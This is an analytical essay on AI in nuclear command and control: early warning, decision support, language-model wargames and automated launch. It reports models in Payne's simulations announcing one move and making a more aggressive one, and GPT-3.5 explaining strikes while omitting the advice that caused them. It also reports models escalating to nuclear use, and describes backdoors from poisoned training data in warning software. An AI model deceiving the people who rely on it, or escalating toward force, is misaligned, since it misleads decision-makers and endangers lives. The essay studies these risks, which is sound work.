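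A crisis may also cause more false alarms. In one of Hays's scenarios, hackers disrupt NATO's networks, Russian missile launchers disperse, and satellites pick up ambiguous heat while radars show unusual reflections over the Arctic. If such conditions made false alarms a hundred times more common, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 99 to 50 per cent, and a government that judged its system by its peacetime record would not know this.

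The details of an alarm can also change the odds that an attack is real. Suppose that one real first strike in a hundred would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms look that small. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50. In the ordinary crisis case, odds of 99 to 1 become about 2 to 1, which is still alarming but leaves about a one-in-three chance that nobody has attacked. An officer cannot make this adjustment if the warning system shows only a light marked "attack" and not the number of missiles.

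### What the United States uses, tests and plans

Most of the AI already in the American warning system appears to follow fixed rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 specialists at a workshop agreed that AI already operates in early warning and signals processing. They described the software that combines data from several command centres as classic AI, which follows rules that programmers write. NORAD's Pathfinder is the clearest named example of newer software. Mishra and Reiner explain that before NORAD introduced it, data stayed in separate systems and operators could not see all of it together.

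Other uses are still in research or trials. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with software that distinguishes missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, according to Hays. Researchers are also exploring how AI could tell real launches from space debris and solar reflections, since roughly this kind of confusion caused Petrov's alarm. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software that would defend military networks without waiting for an operator. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity but says that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work.

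Some of the most ambitious uses are still proposals. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) describes a panel where Major General Ty Neuman said AI should choose the fastest and safest route for an order. Colonel Ryan Rose suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and plan upgrades. It is unclear whether failure prediction is already in use, because Mishra and Reiner list it among existing uses while Rose spoke of it as something the services could do.

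It is also hard to tell how far the government has gone with software that predicts launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to report that AI is increasingly entering such systems. The article is openly critical of the trend, and contracts show what the government has bought but not whether officers rely on it.

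Old equipment limits how quickly any of this can happen. The workshop's participants said much of the American system is not modern enough to support AI in operations. Many components began as analogue equipment and are only now becoming digital. According to Hays, the Space Force is rebuilding the ground systems that process satellite warnings, under a programme called FORGE, and plans to replace its protected communications satellites by the 2030s. New aircraft will replace the E-4B command planes. According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, said the effort also renews all three legs of the triad at once. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology.

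The present warning system relies on a few large, expensive satellites, which a former STRATCOM commander called "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is adding many smaller satellites in different orbits, so that losing one matters less. The large satellites have passed a formal certification for nuclear use, which checks that a system will do exactly what its designers intended, but the newer networks may contribute to NC3 without it. Hays asks how officers should weigh these networks' lower-quality data, and how anyone can certify the learning software that combines it. The workshop's participants knew of no official US guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3. They saw the slow pace of modernization as a chance to settle such questions before the equipment is in place.

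Russia and China publish far less about their systems, and most public claims about them come from American officials and analysts. Gebara (2026), the US Air Force general in charge of nuclear policy, told Congress that China was shifting towards launch on warning, which would make its early-warning system much more important. This is not evidence that AI helps to produce the warnings. Hays advises the United States to expect both rivals to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their command systems, but this is a planning assumption, not a finding. The workshop's participants worried that, without better information, states would assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected its sensors directly to its missiles.

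### How learned software fails

Software that learns from data needs examples, and nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Satellites have recorded many test flights, space launches and battlefield missiles, so the software can learn what a single launch looks like. But developers must rely on simulations to teach it to recognize hundreds of missiles rising together amid jamming and nuclear explosions. The software may learn patterns in the simulations that a real attack would not share.

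The lack of examples also makes testing difficult. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that false alarms happen on fewer than about 3/*n* of days. Demonstrating the rate of one in 10,000 days would therefore take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, and demonstrating the hundredfold improvement would take more than 8,000 years. Engineers can replay old recordings and run simulations much faster than real time, but those tests don't cover conditions that nobody recorded or imagined. Tests of older software have the same limitation, but engineers can read its rules and predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

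Conditions can also change after training. An enemy may introduce a missile with a different engine or flight path, or a wildfire may produce heat in a place where the training data had none. A learned model can give a confident answer in these cases because it cannot reliably detect that they are new. As with submarine-tracking software, the danger is greatest in a crisis, when an alarm also seems most believable.

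An opponent can cause the failure on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that poisoned training data and altered code can create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger later. An attacker can also craft inputs that fool a finished model. Large models are opaque, so such tampering could spread unnoticed. Poisoning a secret military dataset is harder than attacking a public chatbot because it requires access to the dataset or to one of its suppliers, but the attacker may have years to try. In Hays's scenario, the attempts begin months before the crisis.

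Neuman told the panel that if the data are corrupted, there is no way to tell whether the output is right, and that a human must therefore stay in the loop. TWZ quotes him saying that the human is there to make sure the data are "exactly right". An officer cannot do that from the software's conclusion alone, and would need the original readings and time to examine them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, also weakens the check.

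### When two sensors share an error

The requirement for two kinds of sensor relies on their errors being independent. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 100, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day once in 10,000 days, the rate in the earlier example.

If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that affects both, such as a shared recognition model or poisoned training data, the two will agree on a false alarm about once in 925 days, nearly eleven times as often as with independent errors. In a crisis with a 1 per cent daily chance of attack, the chance that a joint alarm is false rises from one in 100 to about one in ten. Separate tests of the satellites and the radars would not reveal the problem, because each sensor's error rate is unchanged.

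Although satellites and radars collect quite different data, a contractor could train the software for both on the same simulated attacks, or one fusion program could interpret both streams before anyone sees them. Software can also make one sensor's result depend on the other's. Hays describes plans for AI that directs sensors to useful targets and divides the tracking among them. If a satellite reports a launch and the software then directs a radar to search that patch of sky with a lower detection threshold, the radar is more likely to mistake noise for a missile. The radar would then appear to confirm the satellite's report independently, even though the satellite's error had prompted the search.

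Software that predicts attacks could cause a similar problem at an earlier stage. If it wrongly reports preparations for a launch, leaders may raise their estimate of the daily chance of attack from one in a million to one in 100. If the sensors later give a false alarm, an attack looks 99 per cent certain. The leaders would think they had two pieces of evidence, the software's report and the alarm, although both were wrong and might have come from the same data.

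These dangers are reasons to keep at least one warning channel outside the fusion software, with its own data and crew. A separate channel would be slower and more expensive, and it would sometimes disagree with the software when the software was right. But comparing sources exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, and that check works only if the sources are independent.

AI could also help with that comparison. A program that continuously checked displays against the original sensor reports might have detected the training tape within seconds. Similar software could detect a drifting radar or a failing chip before it produced a false warning. Ordinary programmed checks may be good enough for some of this work, and they are easier to test. The workshop's participants recommended comparing AI with simpler alternatives before adopting it, which seems particularly sensible here.

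### Getting an order through

Officers treat warnings as confirmed only when they agree, but an order can get through on any one working route. The United States sends an emergency action message over several routes at once, including ultra-high-frequency radio, extremely-high-frequency satellite links and very-low-frequency radio. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive an order without surfacing. An E-6B aircraft transmits these signals through a trailing wire. Crews then check the message against sealed codes, and two people must confirm and act on it.

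If four communication routes each have an 80 per cent chance of working and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.8 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a shared fault that blocks all four would reduce this to about 95 per cent. Adding a fifth or sixth route would hardly help, because the shared fault would block those too.

Software that manages every route could itself become a fault common to all of them. Neuman argues for using it because signals may travel "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and no operator could work out which are safe. AI could detect jamming and move traffic to another link far faster than a person. But a short launch order is already sent over every route at once, which avoids most of the need to choose. Automatic routing would be more useful for emergency conferences and for reports on which forces have survived, since these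 need more capacity and two-way links.

A routing program without access to the sealed codes could delay or lose an order but could not easily forge one, so it mainly threatens the "always" side of the always/never requirement. Hays identifies a less obvious danger to political control, which is that software reconfiguring the network might accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of a conference, in effect passing authority to whoever was still connected. Engineers could reduce both risks by keeping some links that the software cannot alter.

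Maintenance is a safer place to start using AI than attack warning. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that using AI for maintenance carried little risk and could improve safety. A technician can inspect an antenna that the software predicts will fail, and a wrong prediction usually wastes only some time and a spare part. Engineers also see many real breakdowns, which provide training examples that attack warning lacks.

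### More time to decide

Officials mostly hope AI will save time in NC3, because a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Faster processing could help detect a launch and confirm its track sooner. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information. Clearer data could also end a false alarm before forces go on alert.

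Planning might also become faster. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said he would rather ask a president for a couple of minutes to prepare options than a couple of hours. Correll expects AI to spot signs of change before analysts do, which could give leaders days of warning instead of minutes. In that time, a government can talk to its rival or send more submarines to sea. But an early prediction can also frighten leaders and make them more likely to believe a later alarm, so its accuracy matters as much as its speed.

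Cutting two minutes from assessment gives the president two more minutes only if no one uses them for something else. The workshop's participants worried that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and increase the pace of a conflict. Commanders who receive confirmed data earlier might ask for an answer earlier. The president is most likely to keep the extra time if procedures reserve it for checking the evidence and consulting more advisers.

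Governments can also gain time without using AI. A president who trusts the missile submarines, and the links that carry orders to them, to survive an attack can wait until the first warheads would have landed. By then it will be obvious whether the alarm was real.

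## Political control of the decision to launch

A president who waits for the first warheads to land before deciding how to respond still depends on other people for nearly everything he knows about the attack. Nobody can read every satellite report and intercepted message in a few minutes, so officers pick out the important ones, judge what the enemy intends and present a short list of options. Decision-support software could do part of each of these jobs. The president would keep sole authority to order a launch, but the software could strongly influence what he orders.

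Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, distinguishes the exercise of authority over nuclear forces from the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems that make it possible. AI can affect both. He thinks the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", even if no machine gets direct authority over a weapon.

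### Eight minutes with a decision-support system

Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war with a nuclear-armed rival. Satellites report five missiles rising from the rival's territory, and the president has eight minutes to decide whether to launch. The system and timings are invented.

In the first minute, software searches several thousand recent reports and passes forty to the officers assessing the attack. It looks for signs of a launch, so it gives a low score to a report that the rival's other missile crews changed shifts as usual. An officer might have recognized this as evidence against a major attack. But the officers' screens don't show that the report exists, so nobody asks about it.

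*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that detects when crews are fuelling a missile. It could report this as "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The first label describes what the algorithm detected and might lead an analyst to look for more information. The second is a conclusion and could be wrong if the crew is only taking part in an exercise.

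Over the next two minutes, the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the rival has begun a nuclear attack. This figure depends on how the designers expected the rival to behave, even though it looks like a measurement. It can also hide disagreement. If one analyst says 50 per cent and another says 90, their average is 70, and the president would probably want to know why they differ.

In minutes five and six, the software ranks the options according to what its designers programmed it to count. Suppose that striking at once leads to a nuclear war in which the United States suffers a loss of 60 on some scale, whether or not the attack is real. Waiting leads to a loss of 70 if the attack is real and none if it is a false alarm. A program that assumes the attack is real compares 60 with 70 and ranks striking first. If it instead uses the 70 per cent estimate, the expected loss from waiting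 is 49 (0.7 × 70), so it ranks waiting first. With these figures, striking is the better choice only if the chance of a real attack is above about 86 per cent. A program that evaluates only prepared strike plans won't list waiting or a call to the rival's leader.

In the seventh minute, the president asks an adviser whether this could be a false alarm, and the adviser consults the same summary. In the eighth, the president either confirms his identity and gives the launch order or does not. A human is in the loop because nothing can happen without the president's authorization, but by then the software has influenced the evidence, its wording, the estimate and the options.

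Human staffs narrow a leader's choices too. They leave out evidence, use loaded words and favour the plans they have rehearsed. But a president can ask a general why he dismissed a report, and may know from experience which generals exaggerate. Software could also widen a leader's choices, for instance by showing the best evidence that no attack is under way next to the evidence that one is.

Depp and Scharre ask whether people should see the raw data behind a recommendation, and whether nuclear operations should require two separate algorithms trained on different data, much as the existing rule requires two kinds of sensor. Both ideas seem sensible, though a president with eight minutes could not examine much raw data. A simpler safeguard would be to require every list of options to include waiting, with an estimate of what could be lost by doing so.

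### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias could weaken a leader's control even if the software shows him everything. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft, both times with people in the loop. According to Depp and Scharre, human and technical failures together left the operators without a full understanding of the highly automated systems they were running. The case is more relevant than most laboratory studies because it involved trained crews in a real war, but two accidents cannot show how much of the problem was automation bias.

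An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in simulated nuclear crises. Each of its 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data, though the researcher had manipulated it. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive strike.

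In that last crisis, 8.8 per cent of participants without the AI launched a strike, compared with 31.4 per cent of those whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises. In the third group, whose AI had made one obvious mistake during the earlier crises, 9.1 per cent launched a strike.

With 113 participants, these percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 launching a strike. The main result therefore depends on eight extra launches. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups is about 5 to 41 percentage points, so the experiment provides fairly good evidence that the advice had an effect but a poor estimate of its size.

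The participants are weak substitutes for commanders. About 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Even without an AI, about one in eleven chose to start a nuclear war on thin evidence, which suggests that some did not treat the decision as they would a real one. A leader who knew that millions of lives were at stake might examine the evidence much more carefully. But that leader would also be under far more stress, might face thousands of indicators that were impossible to check, and might have relied on the system successfully for years. Automation bias could therefore be either stronger or weaker in a real crisis.

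The experiment also had no group that received the same bad advice from a human expert. People might follow a confident general just as readily, in which case the result would show deference to advisers of any kind. Asking several advisers would not help much either if they all relied on the same summary, just as two sensors with the same fault can both raise the same false alarm.

The thesis's most useful result may be that one visible failure during training removed the effect. Commanders could cheaply practise with systems that sometimes make serious mistakes. However, the final test used only a false recommendation, so it cannot show whether people who had seen the AI fail would also ignore a correct one, which would be dangerous too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early hype about a technology and later periods in which people trust it less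 than it deserves. Training should therefore teach commanders when the software is likely to be right as well as when it fails.

### Language models in command of imaginary states

Some researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play the role of the leader. No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the tests matter because such models could write assessments or propose options for the people who decide.

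Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises for *AI Arms and Influence*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population.

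The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached or passed certain levels on this ladder.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Limited nuclear strike | Threat against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games. Payne gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use, and others tend to repeat this second result. It may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the count appears to include every action at or above a limited strike, and the ladder puts a threat to destroy cities above several kinds of actual strike. A model that only made the threat could therefore count as having used nuclear weapons.

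All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. Under this rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder, and the opponent did not learn that the escalation was accidental. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the rule turned them into an attack on cities.

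Threats seldom made the opponent back down. Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. When the models reduced the violence, the most they did was return their forces to their starting positions.

The models also frequently departed from what they had announced. Actions roughly matched announcements in 72 per cent of Claude's moves, 75 per cent of GPT-5.2's and 50 per cent of Gemini's. At low levels of violence, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its middle and high-level actions were more aggressive than announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and some of the reasoning Claude produced fits that interpretation.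 But the models had to give a separate announcement and action every turn, so they constantly had an opportunity to deceive.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and the median of its most escalatory moves was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons near the front. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and the median was more escalatory than a threat to destroy cities. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

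### How the rules affect the results

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins. A player more restrained than its opponent therefore loses territory, even if restraint would be wise in a real crisis. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but the scoring rules that Payne describes include no separate penalty for losing one's own cities. In the deterrence model, that loss makes up most of *C*, the cost that retaliation imposes on an attacker.

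Some of the instructions also discourage concessions. In the first-strike scenario, each model is told that the opponent is preparing a massive attack, that the side that strikes first will probably survive, and that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In other scenarios, the models are told that backing down will cause allies to defect or encourage challenges around the world. These instructions make it less surprising that no model made concessions.

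Payne answers that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini soon threatened cities. This is good evidence that models differ, but the overall rate of nuclear use is still not a forecast for a real crisis. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings statistically. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models.

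### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger test that avoids some of these problems by asking for one decision at a time, with no opponent and no score. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which are about nuclear escalation. In those, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

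Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of escalation responses and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. ERNIE had the lowest combined rate of nuclear use and threats, at 8 per cent, and GLM the highest, at 23 per cent. Chinese companies developed both models, so the developer's nationality does not explain the difference between them.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but it looks much more cautious in the benchmark. One reason is that Payne's games gave it many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games lasting sixteen turns, roughly the average length of Payne's. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in 64 per cent of its games. The scoring, the instructions and the way Payne counted threats probably explain much of the remaining gap.

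The benchmark's most worrying result for decision support is that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officers could use this inconsistency to get the answer they favour, even without meaning to. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who favours a threat and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that supports him. Staff could reduce this problem by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all the answers.

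More consistent answers would not necessarily be better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The choice of country had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap might reflect real differences in nuclear policy or just the way people write about the two countries, and the benchmark results cannot be used to tell which.

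The multiple-choice format also excludes much of what a government would do, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. In a smaller test with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation. Most of the alternatives they proposed across all subjects were variations on the listed options, so the format probably does not badly distort the results.

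### People and models in the same crisis

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same test, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than human leaders. The undergraduate thesis allows a direct comparison, though with older models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the same five crises as people did, with ten runs for each condition. They rated the risk higher than people did in three of the five. In the final crisis, neither model launched a strike without AI advice. After reliable advice in the earlier crises, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four, compared with 31 per cent of people.

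Across all the crises, GPT-3.5 launched significantly more strikes than people did. GPT-4 also launched more, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For five of its nine strikes in the final crisis, GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI advice in its explanation and instead described the warning data as alarming, though it had never struck on those data alone. A commander who asks a language model to explain its recommendation may therefore get a plausible account that leaves out the real cause.

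In another comparison, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China war game. Jensen and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the models can be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers change with the scenario. Payne goes further and calls the models significantly more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options, so it offers only indirect evidence about nuclear use. Both comparisons suggest that language models are more likely than people to choose force, but the models in the thesis, at least, are several generations old.

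### How close AI should come to the decision

Shanahan thinks frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, worsen automation bias and create a more insidious danger he calls "epistemic capture". He is just as worried about the conventional systems that feed into nuclear ones, which limits on nuclear systems alone would miss. The undergraduate thesis recommends a moratorium on opaque models in nuclear decision support, including high-level early warning, until they become more reliable and easier to explain.

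Peters wrote *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. He quotes Shanahan with approval and agrees that people must choose the targets and the course of action. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how a war might escalate. In his example, planners are considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model that simulates China's leaders might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters invented these figures as an illustration.

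Peters would also use the model during a nuclear war. If the president ordered a response to a Chinese nuclear strike, a commander could ask it which option was most likely to end the fighting and which was most likely to bring a full-scale attack. The model would be only one input. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can.

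A model's predictions of nuclear use are hard to test because no great power has ever used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a strike on Hawaii was below 2 per cent, analysts would need about 150 similar crises in which no strike occurred. Peters could fairly reply that human experts have no such record either and that a model only has to do better than they do, but nobody can show that it does without outcomes to check against.

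In Payne's games, each model forecast its opponent's next move, which provides a limited test of prediction. The forecasts were generally fairly accurate but could fail badly when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to victory at turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. The models could learn from their opponents' previous moves in the same crisis, whereas a model of China's leaders would have no record of how they behave in a nuclear war.

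Peters's case is much stronger for peacetime planning than for wartime decisions. Planners could use a model to find reactions they had overlooked, and experts would have weeks to challenge them. The model could be useful for this even if its probabilities were inaccurate. During a war, a commander might treat the difference between a 10 and a 12 per cent risk as meaningful when another run of the model would have produced a different result. A reasonable rule would be to use AI to add possibilities during planning, but not to rank nuclear options for a leader in a crisis until there is much better evidence that its rankings are reliable.

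### The June 2026 memorandum

US policy is moving towards faster adoption of military AI. On 5 June, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon must review the policy every year after that. The memorandum also requires the AI systems that the Pentagon adopts to respect the chain of command. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), advanced systems must also be reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable.

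The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's policy, according to *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the memorandum orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products. The firm thinks the directive could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The privacy organization EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports civil liberties only in words.

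The new directive was due by 3 September, but whether the Pentagon has issued it remains unconfirmed. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The Straits Times' report on the announcement, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, does not mention the directive.

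A new directive might do little to strengthen political control of nuclear weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update, but that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A program that ranks options for a president does not attack anything, so a policy on weapon systems may not cover it. The program in the eight-minute example would also keep the chain of command intact, because it leaves the order to the president. A policy for decision support would need other requirements, such as showing officers what the software left out and testing whether it gives the same answer when the same question is repeated.

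Another part of the memorandum could affect decision support more directly. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), government departments must ensure that no company or other outside body can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This would stop a supplier from switching off a system during a crisis, or replacing a model that officers had tested with one they had not. It would also stop a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault from correcting it without permission.

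## Automated launch as a threat

Political control leaves a leader free to back down, which can make nuclear threats less credible. Suppose a nuclear state threatens to use its weapons if a nuclear-armed rival crosses some line, and the rival crosses it. Carrying out the threat could destroy the state that made it, so its leader would do better to give way. The rival can foresee this and ignore the threat. A state might therefore want less human control over its weapons, because a program set to launch when the line is crossed would do so even if a leader would not.

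### Commitment and chance

Two of Thomas Schelling's ideas explain how an unbelievable threat can become believable. The first is commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If the other driver doesn't notice, or has thrown out his own wheel, they crash. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this idea to automated launch, where a leader who hands the decision to a computer can no longer back down.

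Schelling's second idea is the threat that leaves something to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the same study, retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to avoid an accident.

A small calculation shows why a risk can work better than a certainty. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the rival gives way and loses 19 in a nuclear exchange, while a rival that defies the threat safely leaves it with zero. Let *r* be the chance that defiance leads to a launch and *s* the chance that the rival gives way. The threat is worth making only if

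*s* > 19*r* / (1 + 19*r*)

A state that threatens its rival with a machine certain to fire needs to be 95 per cent sure that the rival will give way, but with a 10 per cent risk of launch it needs to be only about 66 per cent sure. A rival with the same stakes should give way to any risk above 5 per cent, so making the launch certain puts the threatening state in much more danger and adds little useful pressure.

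States can raise the risk without computers, for example by putting missiles on high alert or letting local commanders fire. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in those cases somebody must still decide to launch. Automation could remove that decision, though people would still have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, called Perimeter or the "Dead Hand", but mainly in case a US strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. Almost all the former Soviet officials interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today profile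 (2012) of Valery Yarynich, one of the system's engineers, or in 1986, according to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019).

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains the procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an attack seemed likely, the leadership could send a preliminary command, which opened the communication links and authorized a reserve command post to act. Leaders could send this command without committing themselves to war, because it was not a launch order. The reserve post could order a launch only after confirming that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Special missiles would then fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the silos.

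It is unclear how much choice the people in the reserve post had. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers deep in a bunker who were to launch the command missiles. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or live commands from national leaders. Podvig's account of Soviet documents may explain the disagreement. In the 1980s, officials discussed an automatic mode that they would activate in a tense period and announce to the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated in that mode. His account is the most convincing of the three because it draws on Soviet documents, although he warns that the record is fragmentary.

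Less is known about Perimeter's current state. Ryabikhin reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) reports that a former commander later called it improved and functioning. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that the system's central component uses AI software, but says its capabilities are unknown. Neither commander's statement shows whether officers still make the final decision.

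### Retaliation and coercion

Perimeter strengthened the second link in the chain of retaliation, the chance that an order gets through. Suppose a strike on the leadership cut that chance from 0.95 to 0.05. With the other earlier figures unchanged, the probability of retaliation would fall to about 0.04, just below the 0.05 needed to deter. A backup that raised an order's chance of getting through from 0.05 to 0.60 would raise the probability of retaliation to about 0.51.

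Such a backup can also make a government more patient. Two people who knew the system, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said that it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. A leader who trusted Perimeter could wait, like a president who trusts his submarines. The system could have this effect even if it was kept secret. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain its command procedures to Washington.

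An automated threat meant to coerce an opponent would affect the third link, the leader's choice. It would have to be public, because it can't coerce an opponent who doesn't know about it. It might also respond to something much less than a nuclear attack, such as a conventional air strike. Unlike Perimeter, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, such a system would remove the opportunity to reconsider.

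### The British experiments

No state is known to have made such a threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain, published in *International Organization* in January 2026. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

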